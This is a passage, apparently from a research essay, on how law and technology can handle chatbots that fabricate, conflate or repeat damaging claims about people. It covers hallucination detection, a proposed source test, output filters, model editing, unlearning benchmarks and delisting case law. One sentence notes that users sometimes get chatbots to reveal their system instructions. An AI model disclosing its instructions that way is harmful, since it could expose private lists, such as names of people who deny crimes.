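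One check is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. A model that is inventing a detail will often invent a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. A method called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary.

Tan and colleagues tested this check on science and trivia questions with four small open models. Its score was the chance that it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from one attempt to the next, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that the model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so the check may become less useful as models improve.

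Using a second model helps detect repeated errors. Tan and colleagues trained detectors on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer, which scored 0.69 to 0.86 on repeated errors. Adding signals from a different model raised the range to 0.79 to 0.93. That might be good enough for a provider to decide which accusations to hold back for review, but not to settle whether Verrill is a thief. The model may make the same mix-up every time, or give inconsistent answers about a true but obscure fact.

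Comparing an answer with the pages the system retrieved gives a clearer result, as in the Munich publishers' case, but it shows only whether the pages support the accusation, not whether the pages themselves are right. An answer can also be right without full support, as were many of the AI Overviews in Oumi's tests that contained an unsupported claim.

If the model answered without retrieval, the provider can search the model's training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that does this in real time for the open OLMo models, across trillions of tokens. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar tool, SimpleTrace. From each position in an answer, SimpleTrace finds the longest run of words that also appears verbatim in the training text. It discards runs contained in longer ones and retrieves the documents where the rest appear. In Verrill's case,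 his name might match a list of club officers, and the words "defrauded the club of" might match reports about other people. If no document contains both, the model probably combined them.

That conclusion needs some caution, because these tools match exact wording and the model may have learned the accusation from a paraphrase or a translation. Searching for every document that contains Verrill's name would catch the paraphrases and most translations. A match proves that somebody wrote the words, but not that they are true or that the model learned them from that document.

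The larger problem is access to training data. *OLMoTrace* notes that its method works for any model whose provider has the full training data, but most large providers do not publish theirs. Without that data, noyb could only search newspaper archives for a link between Holmen and a murder, and it found none. This was a reasonable substitute because newspapers would probably have covered such a notorious crime. Finding nothing in the archives about a rowing club's accounts would be much weaker evidence.

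### The source test

All these checks are better at showing where a claim came from than whether it is true, and the source test is based on that. A person who objects to a damaging factual claim shows that the chatbot generated it and denies that it is true. The provider must then produce a source, meaning a document about this person that contains the claim and was written independently of the chatbot. If the provider cannot do so within a fixed time, it must stop generating the claim. Nobody has to prove the claim false, and the provider may restore it if a source turns up later.

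The test resembles the German duty to name facts that support an accusation, but it is less demanding for the provider. Under German law, a speaker whose facts are challenged must also prove that the accusation is true.

| Claim | Person must prove it false | Provider must prove it true | Source test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated accusation, with no records either way | Stays | Goes | Goes |
| True conviction that only a printed newspaper reported | Stays | Goes, unless the provider finds proof | Goes, unless the provider finds the report |
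| False press report, faithfully repeated, that the person cannot disprove | Stays | Goes | Stays |

The test works best on fabricated claims. If a chatbot generates the £14,000 accusation and no article, police report or court file contains it, the provider cannot produce a source and must remove the claim. The flooded ledgers do not matter, because nobody has to establish what happened to the money. Conflated claims also fail the test if somebody reads the documents and notices that they concern other people, as Martin Bernklau's court reports did.

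A true claim is harder to prove when its only surviving source is offline. Suppose a court convicted a builder of bribery in 1991 and only a county newspaper reported it, on paper. Somebody later retold the story on an internet forum, the post became part of the model's training data, and the forum has since closed. The builder denies the claim, the provider finds nothing online, and a true conviction disappears from the chatbot's answers. He may have complained because he knew how hard the report would be to find. Requiring a signed denial, with a penalty for lying, would deter some people like him. The provider could also send somebody to the newspaper's archive, but it is unlikely to pay for that to defend one answer.

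If the provider has kept its training text, it will find the forum post, and the adjudicator must then decide whether an anonymous post counts as a source. If it does, the provider can keep the claim about the builder's conviction, but it can also keep every rumour that anyone has posted about an innocent person. If it does not, the provider will have to remove more true claims.

The test does not catch errors in press reports. If the local newspaper had accused Verrill on the word of the hostile committee member, a chatbot that repeated the report accurately would pass, and the false accusation would stay. Verrill would have to get the newspaper to correct its story or rely on other law, such as delisting law or English libel law, under which the truth of the report matters. After a correction, the provider could no longer point to a source that stands by the accusation, but this would help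 Verrill only if the provider's system used the corrected version.

A site full of machine-written articles could also copy the accusation against Verrill from the chatbot, and the provider could then produce that page as the chatbot's source. The page would not be independent, but that may be hard to prove unless the provider's logs show that the chatbot made the accusation before the page existed.

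Even a reliable source can leave the wording in dispute. The 28 September Overview about Keene described a drug sentence. If a court record confirmed the sentence, an adjudicator would still have to decide whether it supports "former drug-dealing kingpin". That would take much less evidence than deciding what Keene did in the 1990s, because the adjudicator could compare the court record with the Overview.

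## Whether a proven falsehood can be removed from a model

Suppose the rowing club's ledgers turn up and show that the missing £14,000 went to a boatbuilder. Tomas Verrill can now prove that the chatbot's accusation of fraud is false, whichever side bears the burden of proof. The provider still has to stop the chatbot from repeating it, but the underlying model has no separate record of the accusation to delete.

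A provider can put controls around the model, give it better text to work from, or change the numbers inside it. Controls are quick and cheap to add but leave in place whatever produced the accusation. Changing the numbers might fix that cause, but researchers have mostly designed those methods for things the model learned from its training text, and an invented accusation was never in that text.

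### Filters and instructions

A name filter is simple software that checks the user's question, the chatbot's answer or both against a list of names. If "Tomas Verrill" is on the list and appears in the text, the system stops. OpenAI apparently used such a filter for Alexander Hanff, whom ChatGPT had declared dead. Adding a name takes minutes. Binns and Edwards point out that these filters block both too little and too much. A filter for "Tomas Verrill" would miss "Tom Verrill" and "the accountant who left the rowing club in 2019", and it would block every other Tomas Verrill, along with anything true about this one. A filter that checks only questions is even weaker, because a user can ask who took the club's money without naming anyone.

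An output classifier is a second model that judges the meaning of a draft answer. It could let through "Verrill kept the club's accounts" and stop "Verrill robbed the club", however the chatbot phrases it. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) describes a version called CURE. The main model writes a draft, the system searches a list of excluded facts for related entries, and a corrector model rewrites the draft if it reveals any. The researchers trained the corrector on pairs of leaking and clean answers. When they had GPT-4o remove the excluded facts, it often left some of the information in, so they had to check its rewrites. Partial removal would matter for Verrill because it would leave a vague insinuation, which is harder to disprove than a detailed accusation.

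A classifier could automate the source test by holding back any accusation against a named person for which the system finds no source. Because it wouldn't rely on a list of complaints, it would also protect people who don't know what the chatbot generates about them. The provider would pay for an extra search and a second model's judgment each time a draft contains an accusation against someone.

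System instructions are text that the provider places before the user's message. Binns and Edwards suggest that they could include the names of people who have asked the provider not to mention them. This needs no new software, but models do not always follow instructions, and the model must process the whole list before each answer. Ten thousand entries of thirty tokens each would add 300,000 tokens to every conversation. Users also sometimes get chatbots to reveal their instructions, which could expose Verrill's name on a list of people who deny crimes.

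Binns and Edwards call all such measures brittle because the information about the person stays in the model. This objection is strong when the model learned the accusation from an article, but weaker when the model made it up. In that case, the model behind the filter contains no information about a fraud by Verrill, only a general tendency to name a culprit when it completes sentences about missing money.

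### A corrected record

If the system uses retrieval, the provider can make sure it finds a document that corrects the falsehood. For Brian Hood, that could be the court record commending him as a whistleblower. For Verrill, it could be a report on the rediscovered ledgers. The provider could also keep its own index of corrections and have the system check it whenever a question or draft mentions somebody listed there.

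A corrected record lets the chatbot give a curious employer an accurate answer instead of none. Google's system did something like this after the Munich publishers complained, when later overviews included a warning not to confuse them with the dubious company. But retrieval depends on the quality of the documents it finds, as Binns and Edwards note, and the model may summarise them badly or mix in something from its training. A correction can also spread the accusation, because an employer who had never heard of the missing money now reads that Verrill did not take it. Verrill may therefore prefer that the chatbot say nothing.

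The remedy is easier when the false claim comes from a page the system retrieves. The provider can drop that page from its index, as a search engine delists a link, so the model no longer receives it when generating an answer. But the model may still have learned the claim from a copy in its training text.

### Training the model to decline

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. To make a model decline questions about Verrill, the provider writes many such questions, pairs each with a reply such as "I have no reliable information about this person", and adjusts the model's parameters until that reply becomes likely.

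In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) used extra training to try to make two open models forget facts about 200 real public figures. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Before the extra training, the Llama model correctly answered 92% of questions about those people and 92% of unrelated questions. Afterwards it still correctly answered 52% of the questions about them, but only 74% of the unrelated ones. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell mainly because of over-refusal, where the model declines questions it should answer.

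Refusal training has an advantage for invented claims because it requires only questions, which the provider can write without finding a source. A more general version would teach the model to decline whenever it has little information about a private person. That would address the cause Kalai and colleagues identified, that companies reward guessing. It would reduce invented claims about everybody, but it could not guarantee Verrill that the chatbot will never call him a thief again.

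### Editing a stored fact

Model editing changes a small fraction of a model's parameters so that it associates a different fact with a name. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then scrambled its internal representation of the name, which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the scrambled run, restoring one internal state at a time to its original value to see which states brought the answer back.

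Across 1,000 factual statements, scrambling the name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The recovery came mostly from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes one token at a time. Meng and colleagues concluded that this part works like a lookup table, in which the key is the representation of a name and the value is what the model recalls about it.

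In that table, a grid of numbers W turns each key into a value. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing, moves the Space Needle to Paris as follows:

1. It computes the key k\* for "Space Needle" by placing 50 short random texts before the name and averaging the results.
2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
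3. It replaces W with a new grid Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the added term is called "rank-one" because it is a column multiplied by a row. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the added term becomes v\* − Wk\*. For any other key k, the value shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, a number that measures how much k resembles k\*.

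The side effects follow from that last number. In the simple case where C has no influence and all keys have length 1, a key at right angles to k\* keeps its old value, while a key with a similarity of 0.9 receives 90% of the change. An edit can therefore also affect similar names. It would probably fail altogether for Jeffrey Battle, the technology expert whom ChatGPT merged with a terrorist of the same name, because the method averages away the context that distinguishes the two men and an edit that cleared one would also clear the other.

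Meng and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 facts. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. According to Binns and Edwards, a later version inserts tens of thousands of facts, with some loss of performance elsewhere. But the original method changes one fact at a time and in only one direction. An edit to Verrill's name might change the answer to "Why did Verrill leave the rowing club?" without changing the answer to "Who defrauded the rowing club?" *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, warns that if a provider inserts a correction without suppressing the false claim, the claim can reappear when the model reasons through several steps.

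Editing also requires a true statement to replace the false one. This is easy for Hood, who was the whistleblower. Before the ledgers turned up, nobody could have supplied a true statement about where the club's money went. ChatGPT falsely accused Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, of killing his sons. No such event took place, and the absence of an event is awkward to insert as a fact about him.

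### What unlearning tries to do

Unlearning makes a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text. Researchers use the word loosely, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for a precise goal. Nobody should be able to tell the changed model from one that the developer trained from scratch on the retain set, which is all the training data except the text to be removed (the forget set). In practice, researchers settle for a small difference between the two models.

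Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Ordinary training raises this probability for the training text. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the reverse for the forget set. It adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L_forget = average over F of log π(y|x)

On its own, this damages everything else the model can do, so most methods add a retain objective, which keeps the probability of the remaining text high:

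L_retain = − average over R of log π(y|x)

The developer then minimises L_forget + λ L_retain, where λ sets how much weight the retained text gets.

Gradient ascent has a flaw that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call catastrophic collapse. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the method keeps pushing just as hard against a sentence that the model has long stopped generating. The damage accumulates until the model produces gibberish. Their replacement, negative preference optimisation, uses this objective:

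L_NPO = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability and β is a constant the developer chooses. This quantity cannot fall below zero, and the push weakens as the sentence becomes less likely. With β = 1, once the sentence's probability falls to a hundredth of its original value, the push is about 2% as strong as under gradient ascent. On the TOFU benchmark, which tests whether models can forget invented authors, earlier methods had difficulty removing a tenth of the material, while Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when removing half.

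### A fabricated claim leaves nothing to forget

All of this assumes there is a forget set, F. For Verrill, F would be the training documents that state he defrauded the club. If the model invented the accusation, there are no such documents, so F is empty and R is the same as D. The model trained without F is then the original model, with the same tendency to accuse him. By the strict definition, the provider has unlearned the accusation perfectly without doing anything, even though the chatbot can still repeat it.

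The provider might look for other text to remove. The model may have combined a list of club officers with reports of other treasurers who stole, but the list and the reports are accurate. Removing a few of the reports would not help either, because the model would learn the same pattern from the thousands that remain. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing the effect of particular examples, which it calls untraining, from removing the whole pattern those examples illustrate. Here the pattern to remove is the model's tendency to complete an accusation about somebody it has no information on, which has little to do with Verrill in particular.

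One reply is that unlearning algorithms still work. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation need only a question and an answer to suppress, and the provider can use the chatbot's own accusation as the answer. Yoon and colleagues would call this suppression rather than unlearning. The distinction matters because the provider has no clean model to use as a benchmark, so it can only keep asking questions and counting how often the accusation appears.

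Suppressing one sentence also does not determine what the model generates instead. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) summarises earlier work on a problem with training models to forget invented answers: aggressive unlearning damages the model, but after gentle unlearning it generates another fluent invention. "Verrill defrauded the club" might be replaced by "Verrill was dismissed for forging invoices". One solution is to train the model towards "I'm not sure" at the same time, which again relies on refusal training.

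The newest attempt, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), compares generated text with trusted evidence, marks unsupported passages, traces them to a few pathways inside the model and edits those pathways. This may work for things a model has memorised wrongly. Its designers acknowledge that missing knowledge may require a correction instead. They tested the method on general benchmarks, not on false accusations. *Generative Model Unlearning* likewise concludes that false associations a model has learned need different treatment from its tendency to make things up when it has no information.

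A provider could try to find out whether its model has stored the false accusation. Staufer measures how much more probable a fact becomes in a model's output when it follows a particular person's name instead of "this person", then subtracts the same difference for similar names. If "Tomas Verrill" raises the probability of "defrauded the rowing club" no more than similar names do, the model has probably stored no accusation against him. Staufer designed the measure for true facts and tested it on 200 people with 15 models, so a provider would have to adapt it, but it would still give better evidence than asking the chatbot.

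Conflated claims come from training text that is true. To make a model forget the bribery scandal around Hood, the provider would have to remove the reports that name the real culprits and credit him with exposing them. For Martin Bernklau, it would have to remove his own court reporting.

Unlearning was designed to make a model forget specified training data, called the forget set, and only a claim repeated from the training data has such a set. If a newspaper falsely reported that Verrill stole the money, the provider can try to make the model forget the article and every copy, paraphrase and translation of it. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024) describes finding the forget set as one of two major challenges of real-world unlearning, but its benchmark, like most, skips this step by supplying the set.

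### Experiments on invented authors and news articles

TOFU tests whether a model can forget individual people. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained two small models on all of this material, then applied four unlearning methods to 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors were fictional, the researchers knew the models had learned about them only from this training. They could also train comparison models that had never seen the authors to be forgotten.

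None of the methods worked well. When the models had two authors to forget, a statistical test could still easily distinguish them from the comparison models. With more authors to forget, some methods scored well on forgetting but damaged the models so badly that an answer could end with "running running running". The damage was greatest for knowledge closest to the target. In one test, answers about the other invented authors got worse fastest, answers about real authors held up better, and general knowledge barely changed.

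A crude removal method can do much wider damage. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) reports *TOFU* experiments in which using gradient ascent to remove information about a single invented author cut accuracy on the remaining ones from 70% to 39%, and on general knowledge from 83% to 22%. Gradient ascent is the weakest baseline in that paper, which proposes a better method, so these results are closer to the worst case than to the best available practice.

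*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used longer and more realistic text. It checks six things: whether the model no longer recites the text, cannot answer questions about it, gives no sign that the text was in its training data, keeps its other abilities, and copes with both large removals and successive ones. The study applied eight methods to 7-billion-parameter models that had learned either the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. The scores below measure how closely the models' answers about the news articles match the correct ones.

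| Model | Score on articles to forget (lower is better) | Score on articles to keep (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the forgotten articles | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain objective | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation with retain objective | 54.6 | 40.5 |

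Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation both reached perfect forgetting by destroying the model's ability to answer questions about any of the articles. Adding the retain objective preserved some of that ability, but the model still lost half of it with gradient ascent and forgot little with negative preference optimisation.

The row relevant to retraining is the one for the model trained without the articles. That model still scores 33.1 on questions about them, because it can produce part of a plausible answer from everything else it has learned. Removing the articles from a model should therefore not bring its score down to zero.

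### Experiments on real people

More recent work has studied real people. Ye and colleagues compared refusal training, suppression, and training the model on false substitute facts, such as that Stephen King was born in Beijing. The table below gives the results for the Llama model. The last column comes from a separate test of general truthfulness and shows how often the model avoided invented content.

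| Method | Correct on the 200 people (lower is better) | Correct on unrelated questions | Avoided invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 71% |
| Gradient ascent | 47% | 79% | 66% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 35% | 73% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 52% | 74% | 85% |
| Substitute facts, basic version | 62% | 53% | 38% |
| Substitute facts, a newer method (AltPO) | 28% | 53% | 45% |

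Gradient ascent gave the best balance, losing 0.28 points on unrelated questions for every point of forgetting, compared with 0.33 for negative preference optimisation. Negative preference optimisation made the model forget more, but the model still answered a third of the questions about people it should have forgotten, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 19 points. Ye and colleagues think refusal training looks more truthful only because their test rewards a model for declining to answer. On the other model they tried, the refusal-trained version scored slightly worse than the original.

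A model trained on substitute facts about 200 people learns to state falsehoods about them, and it also states more falsehoods about unrelated subjects. A provider that corrected Verrill's record this way could end up with a model that invents more about everybody else. Ye and colleagues found that many substitute facts contradicted each other and that removing the contradictions improved forgetting, but the training still teaches the model to give false answers.

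Side effects on other people are also hard to predict. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used mainly Enron emails, made models forget some employees' private details and measured how much they also forgot about other employees. The loss was almost unrelated to who had written to whom (a correlation of −0.04) but closely related to how similarly two people's data had changed the model's parameters during training (0.73). So a provider that makes a model forget Verrill may not find the people it harmed by testing the model on his fellow club members. The people affected could be strangers whose details happened to train the model in a similar way.

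Information removed from a model can also return. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount of further training, or compressing a model so that it needs less computing power, revealed information that researchers had assumed was gone. Chen and colleagues compared 19 removal methods and found that most mainly changed the model's last layers and left the middle ones largely unchanged, which helps explain why the information can return. Their own improved methods reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Companies routinely compress and update their models, so an accusation could return unintentionally.

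Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the ones people talk to. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they are largely limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The experiments therefore do not show whether larger models could lose one fact with less damage to others, or whether they store each fact in more places, which could make it harder to remove.

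### Training again without the text

Retraining a model from scratch without a particular article is the only way to be sure that the article no longer influences it. Unlearning methods are meant to approximate this. Retraining costs as much as building the model did, so no provider will do it for each complaint. Binns and Edwards describe a cheaper method called SISA, in which the developer trains the model in segments and saves its parameters along the way. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the segment that contains it. A company has to plan for this before training starts.

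Waiting for the next model is more realistic than removing the falsehood from the current one. Developers filter their training text anyway, and leaving out an article that a court has found false adds little to the cost. Until then, Verrill would have to rely on an output filter. If the model had invented the accusation, there would be no article to leave out, and the next model might invent it again or invent something else.

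### Which remedy suits which claim

| Kind of claim | Remedies that fit | Remedies that do not, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Output check for a source; refusal training; a name filter if these fail | Unlearning and retraining, because no text contains the claim; editing, unless there is a true fact to insert |
| Conflated | Corrected record; output check that the sources concern the right person; editing, if the two people have different names | Unlearning and retraining, because they remove true text about somebody else |
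| Repeated, from a source that has proved false | Dropping the page from retrieval; corrected record; unlearning, or leaving the text out of the next model | Output check for a source, because it finds the false source and lets the claim through |

Remedies that change the model's weights are therefore suited mainly to claims the model repeats from its training data. The cases that started the debate, such as Hood's and Holmen's, involved conflation and fabrication, so unlearning is less suited to them, although it is often treated as the machine version of the right to be forgotten. For those cases, it is more useful for the provider to check the model's output before anybody reads it.

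### How many people might ask

Delisting requests give a rough idea of the demand for removal. Staufer cites an average of 47,000 requests a month for Google to delist a URL, 84% of them from private individuals. Binns and Edwards put the total at about 3 million in the first five years. At 47,000 a month, five years of requests would come to 2.8 million, so both figures probably describe the years after Google Spain. Today's rate may differ. Nearly half of the requests concerned subjects, such as professional life or wrongdoing, for which Google approved at most about a third of requests.

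Binns and Edwards compared this demand with the results of *MUSE* and expected models to degrade significantly if requests reached the hundreds of thousands. That looks too optimistic, because they read the sizes of the forget sets, 0.8 million and 3.3 million, as numbers of documents when they are numbers of tokens. If a news article has about 1,000 tokens, the smaller set contains roughly 800 articles, and the methods did serious damage at that size. At one page of the same length per request, 47,000 requests a month would come to 47 million tokens, nearly 60 times the smaller set. Even if only one request in a hundred led to removal, in less than two months the provider would have to remove as much text as the smaller set contains.

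Removal requests also keep arriving. Lee and colleagues divided the larger set into four parts and had the models forget them one after another, and performance tended to fall significantly with each round. A provider can reduce this loss by handling requests in batches, which Binns and Edwards say works better than removing text piece by piece. But the GDPR normally gives a controller one month to respond, or three in complicated cases, so the provider cannot save up requests for a year.

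The burden may be lighter than this. Chatbots do not make damaging claims about everybody who has complained to Google, and Maini and colleagues expect it to be easier to make a model forget people who appear in only a few documents. Binns and Edwards suggest that unlearning may suit people whom a model has learned something about but who do not appear in so many documents that removal becomes unworkable. Verrill falls outside this group because the accusation appears in no document.

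Scale is much less of a problem for filters. Ordinary software can search a list of three million names in a fraction of a second, and a system like CURE looks up only the entries relevant to the answer. The difficulty with filters is precision, and a longer list makes each mistake affect more people.

### Proportionality

Binns and Edwards propose a way to decide between removal requests if providers cannot satisfy all of them without ruining their models. A regulator or court would apply a proportionality test, as human rights judges do when a state restricts a liberty. It would weigh how seriously the false claim violates the person's rights, how much harm it does and what kind of claim it is. It would also consider the public's interest in useful models and the environmental cost of retraining them. Binns and Edwards cite Anna Popowicz-Pazdej, who argues that approximate unlearning may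 be enough where a provider cannot delete something completely and verifiably.

The proposal is sensible where remedies are expensive, since nobody should retrain a model over a wrong date of birth. A test based on harm would also favour private people, who lose more from one false answer than politicians do.

Proportionality should decide which remedy a person gets, not whether they get one. Binns and Edwards worry about the burden of changing the model, but blocking one accusation in the output takes about the same work whether the accusation is grave or petty. If a model gets someone's hobby wrong, a correction in the provider's index would be enough. If it accuses someone of theft, the provider could block the claim in any wording, run several hundred test questions and repeat them after each update. The provider would change the model itself only for serious claims that keep getting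 past those controls, and only where there is text to remove.

If providers weigh the harm themselves, they will be judging their own errors, and they have seen the complaint but not how the error affected the person's life. Search engines make a similar judgment when they balance privacy against the public's interest, and a regulator can correct their decisions. The same arrangement could work here if the provider had to tell Verrill which remedy it chose and why.

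### When a provider says it cannot be done

A provider may argue that removal is impossible. This argument has some force, because the law rarely demands the impossible, and *Google Spain* limited a search engine's duties to what lies within its powers. A company that cannot find a false association among a model's billions of parameters may deserve the same leniency.

The EDPB's taskforce rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaching the GDPR. This makes sense apart from the text of the law, because the provider chose to build a system it cannot correct and earns money from it. If companies could use that excuse, they would have less reason to develop better correction tools, and those with the least correctable models would have the lightest duties.

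Removing every trace of an accusation from a model's parameters is often impossible, and when the model invented the accusation, it is not even clear what removal would mean. A regulator should accept that. But any company that runs its own chatbot service can stop the chatbot from calling Verrill a thief, if necessary by blocking his name. A provider that calls this impossible usually means that it would cost too much or make the product less useful. Those are arguments about proportionality, and they are weak when the person has no public role.

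The argument is harder for models that anyone can download. The developer cannot recall copies on other people's computers or add a filter to them. Whoever offers a product built on a copy can filter its output, so Verrill can still complain to that provider. A student who runs the model at home answers to hardly anyone. Because the developer cannot correct errors later, it seems fair to expect more care from it before release. It could, for example, train the model to decline questions about private individuals, and test whether the model accuses them when it has no information about them.

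Whether a provider's inability to remove a falsehood should also block or end a model's release depends on how much a ban would achieve. Binns and Edwards note that the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models in several cases of harm to consumers, and that Stanford University withdrew its Alpaca model partly because it generated false information. Deletion is therefore possible, and it makes sense for a system that regularly generates false accusations and whose provider cannot stop it. Hanff's demand for deletion over a single false claim makes little sense. Deleting GPT-4 would have stopped it from generating the claim that he was dead, but OpenAI would have replaced it with another model trained in much the same way.

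## How much accurate information each rule would suppress

The rediscovered ledgers show that Tomas Verrill took no money, so stopping a chatbot from calling him a thief suppresses no accurate information. Most complaints lack such evidence, though, and some come from people who did what the chatbot says they did. Any rule that removes accusations on less than certain evidence will remove some true ones. To count that loss fairly, we must first exclude the true information that European law already lets people remove.

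### True reports that people may have removed

In the CJEU's *GC, AF, BH, ED v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), usually called GC and Others, four people in France wanted Google to delist links. Investigators had questioned one, BH, in an inquiry into party funding that opened in 1995, and a judge discharged him in 2010. Most of the articles about him dated from the start of the inquiry and did not mention how it ended. Another, ED, had received a seven-year prison sentence for sexually assaulting children.

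The Court held that publishing accurate data can become unlawful with time, once they are no longer necessary for their original purpose. The search engine must weigh how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how long ago it happened, the person's role in public life and the public's interest at the time of the request. A link to a report of criminal proceedings may stay only if it is strictly necessary for users' freedom of information. The same rule covers reports of an investigation, even if the person turns out to be innocent.

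The Court also held that even when the link stays, the search engine must arrange its results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, with links to that information first. It must do this no later than when the person complains. A search on BH's name would then show his discharge above the articles from 1995.

In *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), Mr Justice Warby of the English High Court decided similar claims by two businessmen with old convictions. He thought "right to be forgotten" was a misleading name for what they wanted. Part of their case was "a right not to be remembered inaccurately", but they also wanted accurate reports removed from the search results for their names.

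NT1, who had served a sentence for conspiracy to account falsely, made six complaints of inaccuracy and failed on all of them. He also lost on relevance, because he was still in business, showed no remorse and had misled the public and the court. NT2 had received six months for conspiracy to carry out surveillance. His single complaint of inaccuracy succeeded, because a newspaper had wrongly suggested that he profited from the crime and hid the money from creditors. He also won on relevance, because he had pleaded guilty, shown genuine remorse and moved into a different line of business, so the public did not need a warning about him.

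The European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) extended the idea to a newspaper's own archive. In 1994 *Le Soir* named a doctor, G., who had caused a crash that killed two people while he was under the influence of alcohol. He received a suspended sentence in 2000 and obtained formal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online, and the article became the first Google result for his name. Nobody disputed that it was true. Belgian courts ordered *Le Soir* to replace the name with an X, and the Grand Chamber found by twelve votes to five that this did not violate freedom of expression. Voorhoof (2023) notes in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Hurbain v. Belgium* that the Court had never before upheld a change to a lawful article in a news archive.

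The person must substantiate a claim of serious harm before a court may order a change to the archive. The judges tied this burden to changing the archive itself and distinguished it from delisting requests, for which EU law requires no proof of harm. Like delisting, omitting the doctor's name from a chatbot's answer leaves the archive intact, so there is little reason to impose the heavier burden on people who complain about chatbots.

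### Why truth and relevance need separate tests

After police arrested Lorraine Martin, an American, the state erased the record of her arrest under a statute that lets people start afresh. She sued the Hearst newspapers, arguing that their reports of the arrest had become false. This presented a complaint about relevance as one about truth. A federal appeal court rejected her argument in 2015 because the arrest had still happened.

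A person who wants to show that a claim is false needs documents about the past, which get harder to find every year. Showing that the claim is no longer relevant takes facts about their present life, and it gets easier as time passes. Someone accused of a theft thirty years ago may be unable to disprove it but have an excellent argument that it no longer matters.

| | The public still has good reason to know | The public no longer has good reason to know |
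|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Stays, like NT1's conviction | Goes from searches on the name, like NT2's conviction |
| The claim is false | Goes, even if the person is a politician | Goes |
| Nobody can tell | The burden of proof decides | Can go without a decision on its truth |

A court that merges the question of whether a claim is false with the question of whether it should stay available might keep a false accusation because the subject interests the public, although the Court of Justice has held that freedom of information does not protect falsehoods. It might also treat a true report as doubtful because the person has suffered enough. The remedies differ too, because a falsehood should be removed from every answer, whereas a historian asking about drink-driving in 1990s Belgium could still read about the doctor's crash without his name.

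The bottom right cell may be the most useful to Verrill. Before the ledgers turned up, he could have argued that a small club's missing money no longer concerned anybody, whoever had taken it. A regulator who agreed would not have had to decide between the two committee members.

### When to remove a claim that may be true

For claims that still matter, the adjudicator has to choose between two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the claim is false, C_T the cost of removing a true claim and C_F the cost of leaving a false one. Removing the claim is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × C_T. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost of keeping it is p × C_F. Removal is better when the first cost is smaller than the second, which gives:

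p > C_T / (C_T + C_F)

If removing a true claim is as bad as leaving a false one up, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary "more likely than not" standard. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. If "manifest" falsity means that the adjudicator must be 95% sure, the rule in TU and RE makes sense only if removing a true claim is 19 times as bad as leaving a false one up.

That might be right for a newspaper's account of a financial scheme that is still taking people's savings, but it is hard to defend for a chatbot's sentence about a rowing club. Removing a true claim also does less harm when the source stays online, because anyone who looks can still find it. It still does some harm, since NT1's customers would have been much less likely to find out about him.

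Unlike the formula, an ordinary burden of proof doesn't account for how often similar complaints turn out to be justified. When the evidence about one person is inconclusive, that share is the best estimate of p, which need not be 50%. If a provider audits its chatbot and finds that nine in ten unsourced accusations are false, the next unsourced accusation is probably false too, even if neither side can offer any evidence about the person.

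### A thousand requests

In a hypothetical example, a thousand people each ask a provider to remove a damaging claim. The claim is false in 600 cases and true in 400.

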